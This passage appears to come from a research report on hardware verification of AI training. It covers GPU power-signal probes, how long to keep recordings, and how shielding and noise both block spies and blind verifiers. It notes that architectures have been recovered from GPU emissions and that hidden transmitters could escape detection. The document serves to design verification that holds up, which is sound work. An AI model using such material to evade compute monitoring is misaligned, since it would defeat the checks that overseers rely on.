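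It may not protect the operator enough either, since attackers have recovered model architectures from GPUs using similar sampling rates. A much slower probe might do better. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the stages of training differ most clearly below 200 cycles per second. A probe taking 1,000 readings a second would cover that range with a tenth as many readings as the slowest architecture attack described earlier. They did not test that rate, so its accuracy and the protection it would give are guesses.

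Another option is for the probe to summarize its readings and delete the originals. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector uses 30 numbers to describe each five-second recording, which would come to about 2 megabytes per GPU per day. But the rule that catches diluted LoRA needs the full recording. Cankaya also wants verifiers to be able to re-examine old evidence with newer software, so that a cheat has to anticipate future methods as well as current ones. This worries the operator, because future methods may also extract more secrets from the same evidence.

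A reasonable compromise would be to keep full recordings inside the building for a fixed period, perhaps a few months, and then delete everything except the summaries and fingerprints. The period should be long enough for several rounds of random challenges. Both parties would have to witness the deletion, since neither would trust the other's claim that it had happened.

### Shields that also silence the sensor

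Metal walls, power filters and radio noise can stop a spy outside from reading signals that reveal an operator's secrets, but they can also hide those signals from the verifier. An antenna outside a shielded enclosure, for example, would pick up very little from the GPUs inside.

The verifier would therefore have to put its sensors inside the enclosure, next to the most sensitive equipment. Optical fiber can carry their messages out without conducting electricity. Powering them is harder, because a power cable can also carry hidden signals. Cankaya lists how to securely power network taps and the evaluation facility among the unsolved problems, and sensors would have the same problem.

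Changes in electric current can be measured from outside a shielded enclosure, because the enclosure needs power cables and the power filters that MIRI discusses typically let slow signals through. The stages of training differ most clearly at low frequencies, so a probe outside the filter might still recognize training, but a spy on the same cable might too. If the verifier added noise to the cables to stop hidden messages, as MIRI suggests, both would lose the signal.

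Noise hides emissions from everyone except a party that knows the noise and can subtract it. If the verifier generates the noise, it can still listen for the operator's hidden transmitters, but it can also study the GPUs' emissions. If the operator generates it, the GPUs' secrets are safer, but a hidden transmitter could go undetected. The parties could instead seal the noise generator and the listening equipment together and have them output only an alarm, but they would again need cross-checked computers and a limit on false alarms.

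Placing a current probe between the GPU and the filter can avoid part of the conflict. The probe receives the full signal, while the filter and noise protect the cable beyond the filter.
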